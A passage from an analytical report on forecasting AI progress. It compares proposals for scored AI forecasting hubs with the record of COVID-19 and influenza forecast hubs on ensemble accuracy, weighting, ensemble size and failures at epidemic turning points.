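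In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a more ambitious use for a scored record. AI models with read-only access to the companies' code and research notes would forecast disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, and a high enough probability would trigger a pause in development. Because disasters are rare, the same models would also forecast common events, such as release dates and benchmark results, to show whether their probabilities can be trusted. Abaluck judged in June 2026 that the best models still trailed proven superforecasters. The gap has probably closed on at least one test, judging by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

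A harder problem is that each of Abaluck's disaster forecasts is conditional on a company deploying a certain model. If regulators react to an alarming forecast by blocking the deployment, nobody can score the forecast, and the record would then lack scores for the forecasts that had mattered most.

ForecastBench shows that continuous public scoring is technically feasible. According to Epoch AI, its software collects new questions and outcomes every night from prediction markets and from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. A new entrant gets a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its database questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. ForecastBench scores AI systems as forecasters, but a hub for AI progress could copy much of its setup. The hub wouldn't have the same supply of questions, because financial and economic databases produce new numbers far faster than AI benchmarks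 do.

### Fix the measurements first

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, started out trying to forecast AI milestones from public data. The software worked, but the data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so Costa audited the data instead. In slightly simplified notation, a benchmark score is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, p the prompting method or agent software, r the computing budget for producing answers, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε noise. The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. Someone who extrapolates Y usually wants to learn about θ, but Y can also rise because the testers increased the computing budget or changed the judge.

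A change of version can do even more damage. Suppose METR's 50% time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and METR then replaces its set of tasks. If the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. But if results on the new version rise 1.2 times as steeply on a log scale, which is roughly Costa's estimate for METR's switch to version 1.1, the doubling time falls to 5.8 months. The same two years of AI progress would then appear as 11-fold growth on the old version and 17-fold growth on the new one. A forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly could lose to one who didn't, just because the organisers settled the question with the new version.

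Costa therefore wants forecasters to specify the benchmark version, the method of linking it to earlier versions, the exact model and tools, the missing data and the number of independent sources. Finally, Costa wants a test against outcomes, using a proper scoring rule or interval coverage and a protocol fixed in advance. Costa also writes that forecasting need not wait for perfect measurement, so the disagreement with people who want tournaments now is mostly about where to put the effort.

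Sarma and colleagues give similar reasons to worry about benchmarks. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and many leading models then bunched in the high 80s, where a forecast of the next score would show very little skill. Developers also have reasons to push scores up, a problem that CDC's count of influenza admissions doesn't have. Meta, for example, tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the released model.

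The RAND report's remedy is permanent, independent testing organisations that keep writing new tests and withhold some of them. New tests are harder to game, but they make scores harder to compare over many years. This problem would be extreme under the proposal for an *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, whose organisers would change the tasks every year without warning developers. AGI forecasters would get feedback once a year, but scores from different years would not be directly comparable.

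Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a partial solution. They estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one common scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, and they use the scale to forecast future capabilities. A hub could adopt such a scale as its target. But the outcome would then be a statistical estimate instead of a count, and the organisers would have to decide in advance how to handle new data that changed the estimates for old models.

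Another option is to forecast something that government statisticians already measure. Fradkin and colleagues want every contract to be based on an outcome that anyone can check, that the publisher will keep measuring in the same way, that is too large for a trader to manipulate, and that is interesting enough for people to trade. US employment statistics, which cover about 830 occupations every year, meet the first three requirements well. But they measure AI capability much less directly than a benchmark does. Employment of bookkeepers could fall because of AI or because of a recession, and a contract on that fall would pay out either way.

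Some of the quantities people care about most have no agreed definition. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing power per dollar depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on what counts as spending when a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips.

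Rewording a vague question so that it can be scored may change its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether its panel expected AI progress to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, and asked what share of panelists would later choose each description. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for "rapid". The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings were unaffected. The critic recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

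### Use forecasts as scenarios

Better benchmarks would not resolve the objection that accuracy over one year may be weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can be well calibrated on whether a system will score above 90% on a given test next year and badly calibrated on when AGI will arrive. Sempere suggests this is because forecasters learn from short-run questions that things change more slowly than people expect, which may not hold over longer periods.

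Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. In each year without a catastrophe, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second gets a perfect 0. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the forecaster who denied the risk has the better score throughout. A catastrophe would reverse the ranking, but too late to help anyone decide which forecaster to believe about the risk.

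Holders of this view conclude that governments should stop arguing about the year AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They suggest picking futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They also want forecasters to estimate how a timeline would change under different policies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular action would change that chance. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific years as weak ones.

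The time forecasts take to resolve is another reason to plan now. A tournament that opened in December 2026 would not settle its 24-month questions until December 2028. Sarma and colleagues note that by early 2026 some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, and accept that on the shortest timelines most of their proposed infrastructure would arrive too late to matter. They would still build it, because they think lacking it would be far worse than building it unnecessarily.

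Sempere, although sceptical of AI forecasting, warns that scenario planning could be worse, because it may assume even more strongly that the planner knows how events will unfold and may give no signal when every scenario is wrong. Scenario planning also doesn't settle how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues concede that appealing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, and it is hard to see how an official could set a limit without at least a rough probability. Epidemiologists used both methods. Sherratt (2024) evaluates work from separate European hubs for COVID-19 forecasts and scenarios.

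The RAND report also combines them, though with some tension. It warns that calibration may not transfer to AGI, yet it also calls for a method of turning short-run accuracy into weights for long-run predictions, which it calls an open problem. The AI Futures Project goes directly from short-run accuracy to a long-run date. Its forecasters were about right on 2025 benchmarks and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 is on track, although forecasters with later dates scored about as well.

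Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The reviewers found invented citations and overconfident claims in the drafts, and each co-author checked every reference before publication. The way the report was written matters little for its recommendations, because readers can judge the reasons given for them. Its statements about what the field lacks call for more caution, because they depend on how well the models and their reviewers covered a scattered literature.

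### Comparisons with weather and epidemics

Sarma and colleagues contrast AGI forecasting with weather forecasting, where rival groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades. They find AGI forecasting closer to early climate projection or pandemic preparedness, where the important events are too rare to give regular feedback. Seasonal flu forecasting is more like weather forecasting, since new data come in every week. A comparison between AI and epidemic forecasting therefore depends heavily on whether the epidemic forecasts are of an ordinary flu season or the arrival of a new virus.

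*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide collective prediction system, cites meteorology as a precedent because machine-learning models now beat traditional ones at medium-range global weather forecasts. That is a reason to expect better forecasting models, but it doesn't show that forecasts of AI progress can be scored the way rainfall forecasts are. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) borrows from epidemiology for a different purpose, to detect risks in AI systems already in use by looking for correlations in standardised records.

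Sempere doubts that the weather comparison fits. Weather forecasts keep improving as people add supercomputers and researchers, but in AI the true course of events may not be among the possibilities that forecasters consider. Observers generally did not foresee the rise of large language models, for example, and an ensemble would not have helped if none of its members had thought of them. For very short timelines, Sarma and colleagues prefer a comparison with quantitative finance. In their version, many statistical models would take in spending, hiring and test results as they appear, and analysts would adjust the output.

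### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the record of disease forecasting bears on some of them more than others.

1. Does scoring identify reliable forecasts? The case for tournaments assumes that whoever did well in one round will tend to do well in the next. If the ranking reshuffles every season, a leaderboard mostly records luck, though the ensemble may still be worth having.
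2. Does a track record survive abrupt change? Forecasters who earned their scores in calm periods may fail when a new virus variant or a new way of training AI breaks the trend, which is also when people most need them.
3. Does AI offer enough comparable outcomes? Flu admissions supply many outcomes each season, all counted in much the same way. Costa's argument is that AI benchmarks provide far fewer, and that their meaning shifts between versions.
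4. Does short-run skill carry over to AGI timelines? FluSight can't answer this, because its forecasts reach only a few weeks ahead. The evidence has to come from people who have forecast both next year's AI results and the arrival of AGI.

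## What disease hubs show about ensembles and individual forecasters

The top-ranked teams in the disease hubs mostly stayed at the top over whole seasons, but much less consistently from week to week. For anyone choosing in advance, the plain ensemble was usually at least as safe as any single team. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

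Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts from 79 weeks, between late April 2020 and late October 2021, for 55 locations and for one to four weeks ahead. Two of their 28 models belonged to the hub itself, namely its ensemble and its baseline. Outside teams had submitted the other 26. These are some of the overall scores, which cover the 50 states:

| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Outcomes inside 50% interval |
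|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 82% | 45% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| PSI-DRAFT | 1.51 | 34% | 15% |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only model that beat it in every location. Its error was about 60% lower than the baseline's in New York and 10% lower in Vermont, the two extremes. It was also the only model whose coverage came within five percentage points of the target for both prediction intervals. Of the 26 outside teams, 17 beat the baseline, and the median team had about 11% less error than it. A health department that picked a team at random in April 2020 should have expected to do much worse than the ensemble.

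Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, are less impressed by the ensemble. It scored 0.66 and the best team 0.67 on the error of the central estimates alone, so combining dozens of models improved on the best team by about 1%. They are right that the models added little to one another. But nobody could have known at the start which team would be best, whereas the ensemble was available every week from June 2020.

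The teams look worse under a different scoring method. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) compared 22 models, including the baseline, on four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021. Most did worse than the baseline. The scoring probably explains much of the difference from the results of Cramer and colleagues. The horizon doesn't, because most of the models they evaluated beat the baseline at four weeks too. Colonna and colleagues multiplied a calibration score by a score for how informative the intervals were. The calibration score is the p-value from a test of whether outcomes fell between a model's quantiles as often as they should, and it can vary by several orders of magnitude. The information score rarely varies by more than a factor of three. A team whose intervals are somewhat too narrow can therefore lose nearly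 all of its score, while the WIS would penalise it only modestly. The baseline does well under this scoring because its intervals are wide. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, only two of the 26 outside models had better 95% coverage.

### Why the ensemble is rarely best and rarely bad

Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each combination of place, week and horizon, about 17,000 in all. The ensemble was the only model that finished in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it produced the best forecast less often than any other model.

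Both results follow largely from taking a median. If five teams forecast 60, 80, 100, 130 and 180 deaths, the ensemble forecast is the median, 100. If 135 people then die, the team that said 130 beats the ensemble, but the teams that said 60 and 80 do worse because their forecasts are even further below the outcome. Wherever the outcome falls, at least half the teams are at least as far from it as the median is. But some team on the same side of the median as the outcome is usually closer, so the median is seldom the most accurate forecast.

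The same argument applies separately to each quantile of a forecast, but the teams that beat the ensemble may differ from one quantile to the next, so its overall rank can still fall below the middle. In its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, 15 of 26 other models beat it. Still, the median of almost any collection of forecasts would tend to rank in the top half, so the relative WIS of 0.61 is better evidence of skill than the ranks.

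Individual teams' ranks varied widely. Every model ranked first for at least one place and week. JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT tended to finish in either the top or the bottom quarter, because they often gave narrow intervals that were either right or badly wrong. Cramer and colleagues split the period into four phases of the pandemic, and different models led in different phases. Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes ranked in the top three in three of the four phases.

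One week's leaderboard was therefore a poor guide to who would win the next, but a year's leaderboard was considerably more informative. There was also no obvious way to identify the best models without their track records. Some of the best simulated how the disease spreads, while others mostly fitted curves to data, and three of the top seven teams used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

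### Do good flu teams stay good?

FluSight offers a more direct test of whether rankings last, because many of the same models entered in successive seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives scores for both. Ten outside models qualified in both seasons under the same name:

| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
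| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| SigSci-CREG | 1.97 | 1.33 |

The order barely changed between the two seasons. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The three leaders of the first season came second, third and fourth among these ten in the next, and the last two stayed last. The exception is MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which went from slightly worse than the baseline to first place in the whole contest. Ten models over two seasons is a small sample, and it leaves out every team that quit, but the result is evidence against the idea that a team's place on a seasonal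 leaderboard is mostly luck.

All ten models improved against the baseline. Only 6 of 23 models beat it in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. These counts include the ensemble; among outside teams, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second. The teams may have learned to handle hospital admissions, which were a new target in 2021–22. But admissions also rose and fell steeply in the second season, which made the baseline's "no change" forecast easier to beat. A relative score can therefore improve without any forecaster getting better. A hub for AI progress would have the same problem if its baseline assumed that a trend would continue and the trend broke.

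The FluSight ensemble came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. CMU-TimeSeries was the only model to beat it both times. A health official who switched to that model after the first season would have had 13% less error in the second than one who stayed with the ensemble. The ensemble's strength was consistency. It finished in the top half for about 79% of forecasts in both seasons. It matched or beat the baseline in 47 of 52 jurisdictions in the first season and in all 52 in the second, while some individual models had more than twelve times the baseline's error in a particular state.

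Hines and colleagues analysed ten seasons of FluSight and found that no type of model consistently performed best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models when the target was outpatient illness, but this advantage disappeared after the target changed to hospital admissions. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

Hines and colleagues also found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was statistically significant in four of the ten seasons. Practice and feedback may have improved their models, or weaker teams may have dropped out, leaving the more accurate ones. In European COVID-19 data, models with worse recent forecasts of deaths were slightly more likely to drop out the following week. If feedback makes forecasters better, an AI forecasting hub improves its forecasts over time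 just by publishing scores. If feedback only drives out weaker forecasters, the average still improves, but the hub needs a large enough supply of entrants to begin with.

### European hubs

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. It scored each combination of model, country, horizon and target separately. The individual models' median score was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline's score of 1, while the ensemble's median was 0.71. The ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

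Forecasts that were typically no better than "no change" still produced an ensemble with about 30% less error than that baseline. This matters for anyone who expects most early entrants to an AI hub to be mediocre. The quality of entrants may still matter, since many individual forecasts beat the baseline.

Results were similar in ordinary respiratory seasons. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* found that in RespiCast's first two winters, the ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and rounds. Its prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow. It did relatively worse in some weeks, probably in part because fewer teams took part.

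### People against models

Most disease forecasts come from computer models, whereas much AI forecasting relies on human judgement. A contest in the UK compared the two between May and August 2021. People entered forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths through a website, and the organisers submitted the median of the crowd's forecasts to the European hub. For forecasts two weeks ahead, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives the crowd's error as a multiple of the hub ensemble's:

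| Target | Raw counts | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Deaths | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The crowd was slightly worse on one scale and slightly better on the other. With 13 forecast dates, these results are best read as showing no clear difference. The comparison was also imperfect because participants could consult computer models, and the crowd's forecast was itself one of the nine or ten entries that typically made up the UK hub ensemble.

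Earlier contests also gave mixed results. Human forecasters beat computer models at predicting two American flu seasons but lost to them on an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. In Germany and Poland, people did better than the models on COVID-19 cases but worse on deaths. One suggested reason is that deaths lag behind cases, and a model can calculate the effect of that lag more reliably than a person can.

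Self-described experts had no clear advantage over other participants in the UK contest. On the log scale, the experts' combined forecast scored better than the other participants' for cases and worse for deaths, and a forecast combining both groups scored better than either group's alone.

The contest was much less successful at building individual track records. It offered prizes, a public leaderboard and weekly emails, but its 90 participants entered on average in only 2.6 of the 13 weeks. The typical participant made one submission, and only five people took part in ten or more weeks. The study's own authors made 22% of the forecasts. An AI hub that relied on volunteers could easily end up with a good crowd forecast but hardly any track records long enough to compare its forecasters' skill.

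### Does weighting by past scores beat a plain median?

If good teams tend to stay good, the organisers should be able to improve the ensemble by giving those teams more weight. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on the American hub. They took the ten models with the best recent scores and gave each a weight proportional to

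exp(−θ × relative WIS)

where the relative WIS covers the previous 12 weeks and θ controls how strongly the scores count, as λ does in the method that Taylor and Taylor tested. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets 88% of the combined weight of itself and a model with 1.0. Each week a program chose the θ that would have worked best over the recent past, using only the data that had been available at the time.

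Ray and colleagues developed the method using forecasts made up to April 2021, and on those forecasts weighting improved the ensemble for both cases and deaths. They finalized the method on 3 May 2021 and tested it on forecasts made from then until March 2022. Weighting still improved the ensemble for deaths, beating the plain median in nearly every week, but made it worse for cases.

The weighted ensemble's trouble with case forecasts came partly from one model. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Weights based on past scores always lag, because the organisers have to wait for outcomes, so the ensemble began to give Karlen-pypm more weight just as its forecasts were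 failing. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

Karlen-pypm was also one of the most dependable models for deaths. Ray and colleagues think the difference lies in the targets. Reported cases give a few weeks' warning of deaths, so a model that uses them well can predict a change of direction, and will probably be able to do so again. No comparable signal precedes cases. The models with the best records on cases had often just extrapolated the recent trend, which scores very well until the trend changes. A track record is worth more when there is reason to think that whatever produced the good scores will keep working. If someone forecasting AI benchmarks scores well throughout a long period of steady progress, that may show only that they extrapolate well.

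Other studies give weighting limited support. Taylor and Taylor found that for weekly deaths in the US, weights based on past scores gave 95% intervals that were 12% better than those from the plain mean. But the mean is an easy target when some entries are wild. Sherratt and colleagues compared four ensembles on the European data, scoring each against the baseline:

| Ensemble | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks |
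|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.84 |
| Weighted mean | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Plain median | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Weighted median | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

For deaths one week ahead, weighting moved the mean from far worse than the baseline to far better, presumably by reducing the influence of a few extreme forecasts. The unweighted median already limited their influence. Weighting the median did not improve it in any of these columns and made it somewhat worse at four weeks.

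Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reanalysed the European data for the five countries with the most entrants. At each date they built ensembles from the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, with or without further weighting. None of these ensembles consistently beat the unweighted median of all models, and for deaths they did worse than that median more often than they did better.

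The American result for deaths, which this seems to contradict, came from a much longer record. The American weights drew on 12 weeks of forecasts from all the states, or roughly 2,000 scores per model. Becker and colleagues treated each country separately, so each selection rested on fewer than ten scores, which are mostly noise. A long record isn't sufficient, though, since the American weights for cases used as many scores as those for deaths and still failed.

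Noise matters so much because the possible gain from weighting is often tiny. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. Equal weights give their average a variance of 0.55. The ideal weights, about 55% and 45%, reduce it to 0.545, which is less than 1% lower. If a lucky streak leads the organisers to give the better forecaster 70% instead, the variance rises to 0.60, which is worse than with equal weights. Economists have long called this pattern the "forecast combination puzzle". Weighting is worthwhile when forecasters differ greatly in skill. If the second forecaster's variance were 4, the ideal weights would cut the variance of the average from 1.25 to 0.8.

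The American hub used the plain median for most of the pandemic, then switched to weights for deaths in November 2021, after they had worked in prospective tests. Two months later it began capping the weight any one model could get. A new AI hub would do well to start with a median too, and to test weights in the background until it has a long enough record to show that they help.

### How many forecasters are enough?

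Becker and colleagues also built ensembles from every possible combination of the eligible models to see how accuracy changed with size. The largest gains mostly came from increasing the size to four models, after which accuracy levelled off or improved slowly. Almost every combination of four or more models beat the baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so it mattered less which models they included. Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect around four to six models and take the plain median. Hubs have attracted dozens of teams, but because models' errors are correlated, one would expect most of the gain to come from about the first four models.

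Dudley and Eisenberg measured those correlations for the American hub's one-week-ahead case forecasts. The errors had an average correlation of about 0.60 across pairs of models. When they sorted the models into four groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.91. They conclude that the hub had a few families of models instead of dozens of independent views.

Putting a correlation of 0.6 into the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives the following, for forecasters who each have a typical error of 10:

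| Forecasters | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 8.2 |
| 28 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 7.7 |

Under the formula, four forecasters provide more than 70% of the improvement that an unlimited number could. The formula assumes an average of equally good forecasters, and a median of real models doesn't meet that assumption, but the pattern of improvement matches what Becker and colleagues found. A hub needs to recruit more than four teams because some miss weeks or drop out. A bigger pool also makes it more likely that someone will bring a new idea.

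### What a mediocre forecaster can add

When errors are this correlated, adding a less accurate forecaster with independent errors can help more than adding another good one, as in the earlier example. The software by Kim and colleagues can measure how much worse the full ensemble does without a given model. It can also add that model to every possible group of the other models and average the improvements, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team.

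Suppose three forecasters say 90, 88 and 115, the ensemble is their mean, and the outcome is 100:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Own error | Contribution to the full ensemble | Average contribution across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| B | 88 | 12 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 115 | 15 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Although C is the least accurate forecaster, it is by far the most valuable to the ensemble. Without C, the mean would be 89 and the error 11 instead of 2.3. A is the most accurate, but the ensemble would have been slightly better without it because B already provides nearly the same forecast. A scores better when its value is averaged across groups, since it would have been very useful in a group that lacked B. One outcome can't establish any forecaster's value, so a hub would average these figures over many forecasts.

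In the UK contest, some participants forecast deaths directly, while others forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, which software converted into deaths. The second method did badly, partly because participants couldn't see the number of deaths their answers implied. Its error two weeks ahead was almost twice the hub ensemble's on the log scale. Yet combining the two sets of forecasts gave 0.97 times the hub's error, slightly better than the 0.99 for the direct forecasts alone. On raw counts, adding the weaker set raised the ratio from 0.89 to 1.06. So a weak forecaster with different errors may improve an ensemble, depending on how weak it is and how the organisers score the forecasts.

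Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to encourage independence among models. They suggest publishing how much each model improves the ensemble and a table of how strongly the models' errors are correlated, while still requiring every model to beat a naive baseline. Becker and colleagues, however, found that ensembles combining mechanistic and statistical models did no better than those built from one type, and that ensembles whose members disagreed more were not clearly more accurate.

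These findings can be reconciled. A model's type only roughly predicts its errors, since two models of different types that use the same case data may miss the same turning point. A model that disagrees with the others may be capturing something they miss, or it may just be wrong. Becker and colleagues also had few single-type ensembles to compare, and none of their entrants were nearly identical models. Their result is a good reason not to choose forecasters by label, but it doesn't show that independent errors are worthless to an ensemble, since such errors partly cancel when forecasts are averaged.

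Paying forecasters for their contribution to the ensemble, however, would give them a reason to submit numbers they don't believe. Suppose C believes the outcome will be 100 and can guess that A and B will say 90 and 88. An honest forecast of 100 moves the mean only to about 93. To bring it to 100, C would have to submit 122. A proper score for individual accuracy rewards C for submitting 100. A hub could publish both scores, but it would be safer to base prizes and rankings on accuracy and use contribution scores to decide whom to recruit.

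## Where disease forecasts failed

When COVID-19 trends changed abruptly, forecasts of deaths were much more accurate than forecasts of cases. Death forecasts lost accuracy when a wave began or ended, but the ensemble forecast remained useful. Case forecasts became so unreliable in those periods that CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021.

### Case forecasts in three waves

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams sent to the American hub between July 2020 and December 2021. Most were for single counties. For states, only seven of 22 teams' models beat a baseline that assumed cases would stay at their latest level, and for the whole country, 11 did. The abstract is more favorable, reporting that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

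The teams were also badly overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, and one team's 95% intervals contained only 23%. The ensemble was also overconfident when waves were growing. As the winter wave began in November 2020, its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' and territories' outcomes, even one week ahead. Coverage dropped below half again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The last ensemble forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, had the worst WIS of the period, and in most places the count fell outside the 95% interval at all four horizons.

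Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. They classed cases as rising if that number was very likely above 1 and falling if it was very likely below 1, with peaks and troughs in between. Most teams did worst in the rising phase, when they generally predicted too few cases, and second worst in the falling phase, when they generally predicted too many. Cramer and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of deaths.

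Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when the increase was nearly over. In many of the worst periods, the ensemble forecast a possible or probable rise or fall, but cases changed much faster than it predicted.

The baseline always predicts no change, so its median is bound to be poor while cases are rising. It still beat most teams in that phase because its intervals were wider. Suppose the latest count is 1,000 and the next is 1,800. The baseline gives a median of 1,000 and a 95% interval of 400 to 1,600. A team correctly expects growth and gives a median of 1,200 and a 95% interval of 1,100 to 1,300. Scored on the median and that one interval, the baseline gets a WIS of 420 and the team gets 537, where lower is better. The team scores worse despite its better median because its interval was too narrow.

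Two models, the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in all four phases. LNQ-ens1 was the best model by most measures, and its 95% intervals had close to the right coverage in every phase. It combined three machine-learning models, whose weights the team set by hand each week based on the previous week's results. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether LNQ-ens1 would have performed as well in the next two waves.

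The 9.7 million forecasts also cover few independent examples of abrupt change, because many states surged at about the same time and the study period contains only about four national waves. A forecaster who predicted one wave well may have been lucky.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

As noted earlier, reported cases give a few weeks' warning of deaths, while nothing similar precedes cases.

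A simplified example shows how much the warning helps. Suppose 1% of people with a reported case die, always three weeks after the report. Weekly cases have risen from 10,000 to 20,000 to 40,000 and will keep doubling, but a forecaster assumes they will stay at 40,000:

| Weeks ahead | Cases forecast | Actual cases | Deaths forecast | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 100 | 100 |
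| 2 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 320,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 640,000 | 400 | 800 |

If deaths followed cases after a fixed three-week delay and at a fixed rate, a forecaster could misjudge the epidemic completely and still predict deaths perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week, the death forecast could be off by a factor of two and the case forecast by a factor of 16. In reality, the delay and the death rate both vary, so death forecasts have a smaller advantage.

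The hub's results fit this explanation. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), a group that included the hub's leaders, found that the 95% intervals of the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts contained roughly 90% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. At four weeks ahead, coverage was still 88% for deaths but below 80% for cases. Lopez and colleagues add that forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in France also did well, and that those models generally used local case reports.

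Deaths are easier to predict than infections because they come later. But a health department that wants to slow an outbreak needs to know about infections before they lead to deaths, and forecasters were least able to provide that early warning.

Researchers have looked for signals that change before case counts do, such as internet searches, medical claims, online surveys and traces of the virus in wastewater. The results for wastewater are mixed. Reich and colleagues found that digital signals modestly improved case forecasts, mainly while cases were stable, and that the improvement often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

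AI forecasters should therefore ask whether anything measurable comes before the quantity they want to predict. Spending on chips and data centres may give some early warning of larger training runs, but it is much less clear what would give early warning of a new training method.

### How error grows with the horizon

Cramer and colleagues found that error across the teams forecasting deaths in all 50 states was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead, and their error at that distance was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Their intervals were wider, but most of the increase in error came from predicting too few deaths, because the models didn't allow enough for future waves. Accuracy did not clearly differ between forecasts 8 and 20 weeks ahead, which suggests that knowing the current state of the epidemic had lost most of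 its value after about two months, far shorter than an AGI timeline.

Models can improve relative to a baseline at longer horizons even as their absolute error grows. The death baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four. It got worse faster than most of the models did, so only 11 models beat it one week ahead, but 19 did four weeks ahead. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern using a different simple benchmark and formal statistical tests. No team tested did better than the benchmark at one week, but some sometimes did at three and four weeks.

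Reich and colleagues found that the COVID-19 ensemble's advantage over the baseline grew from 33% at one week to 47% at four weeks for deaths, but shrank with the horizon for cases and hospital admissions. The growth for deaths makes sense because "no change" is a good guess for next week and a poor one for next month, whereas case data still contain useful information about next month's deaths. Forecasters had no similar early signal for cases. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that both the skill and the 95% coverage of the FluSight ensemble also fell at longer horizons.

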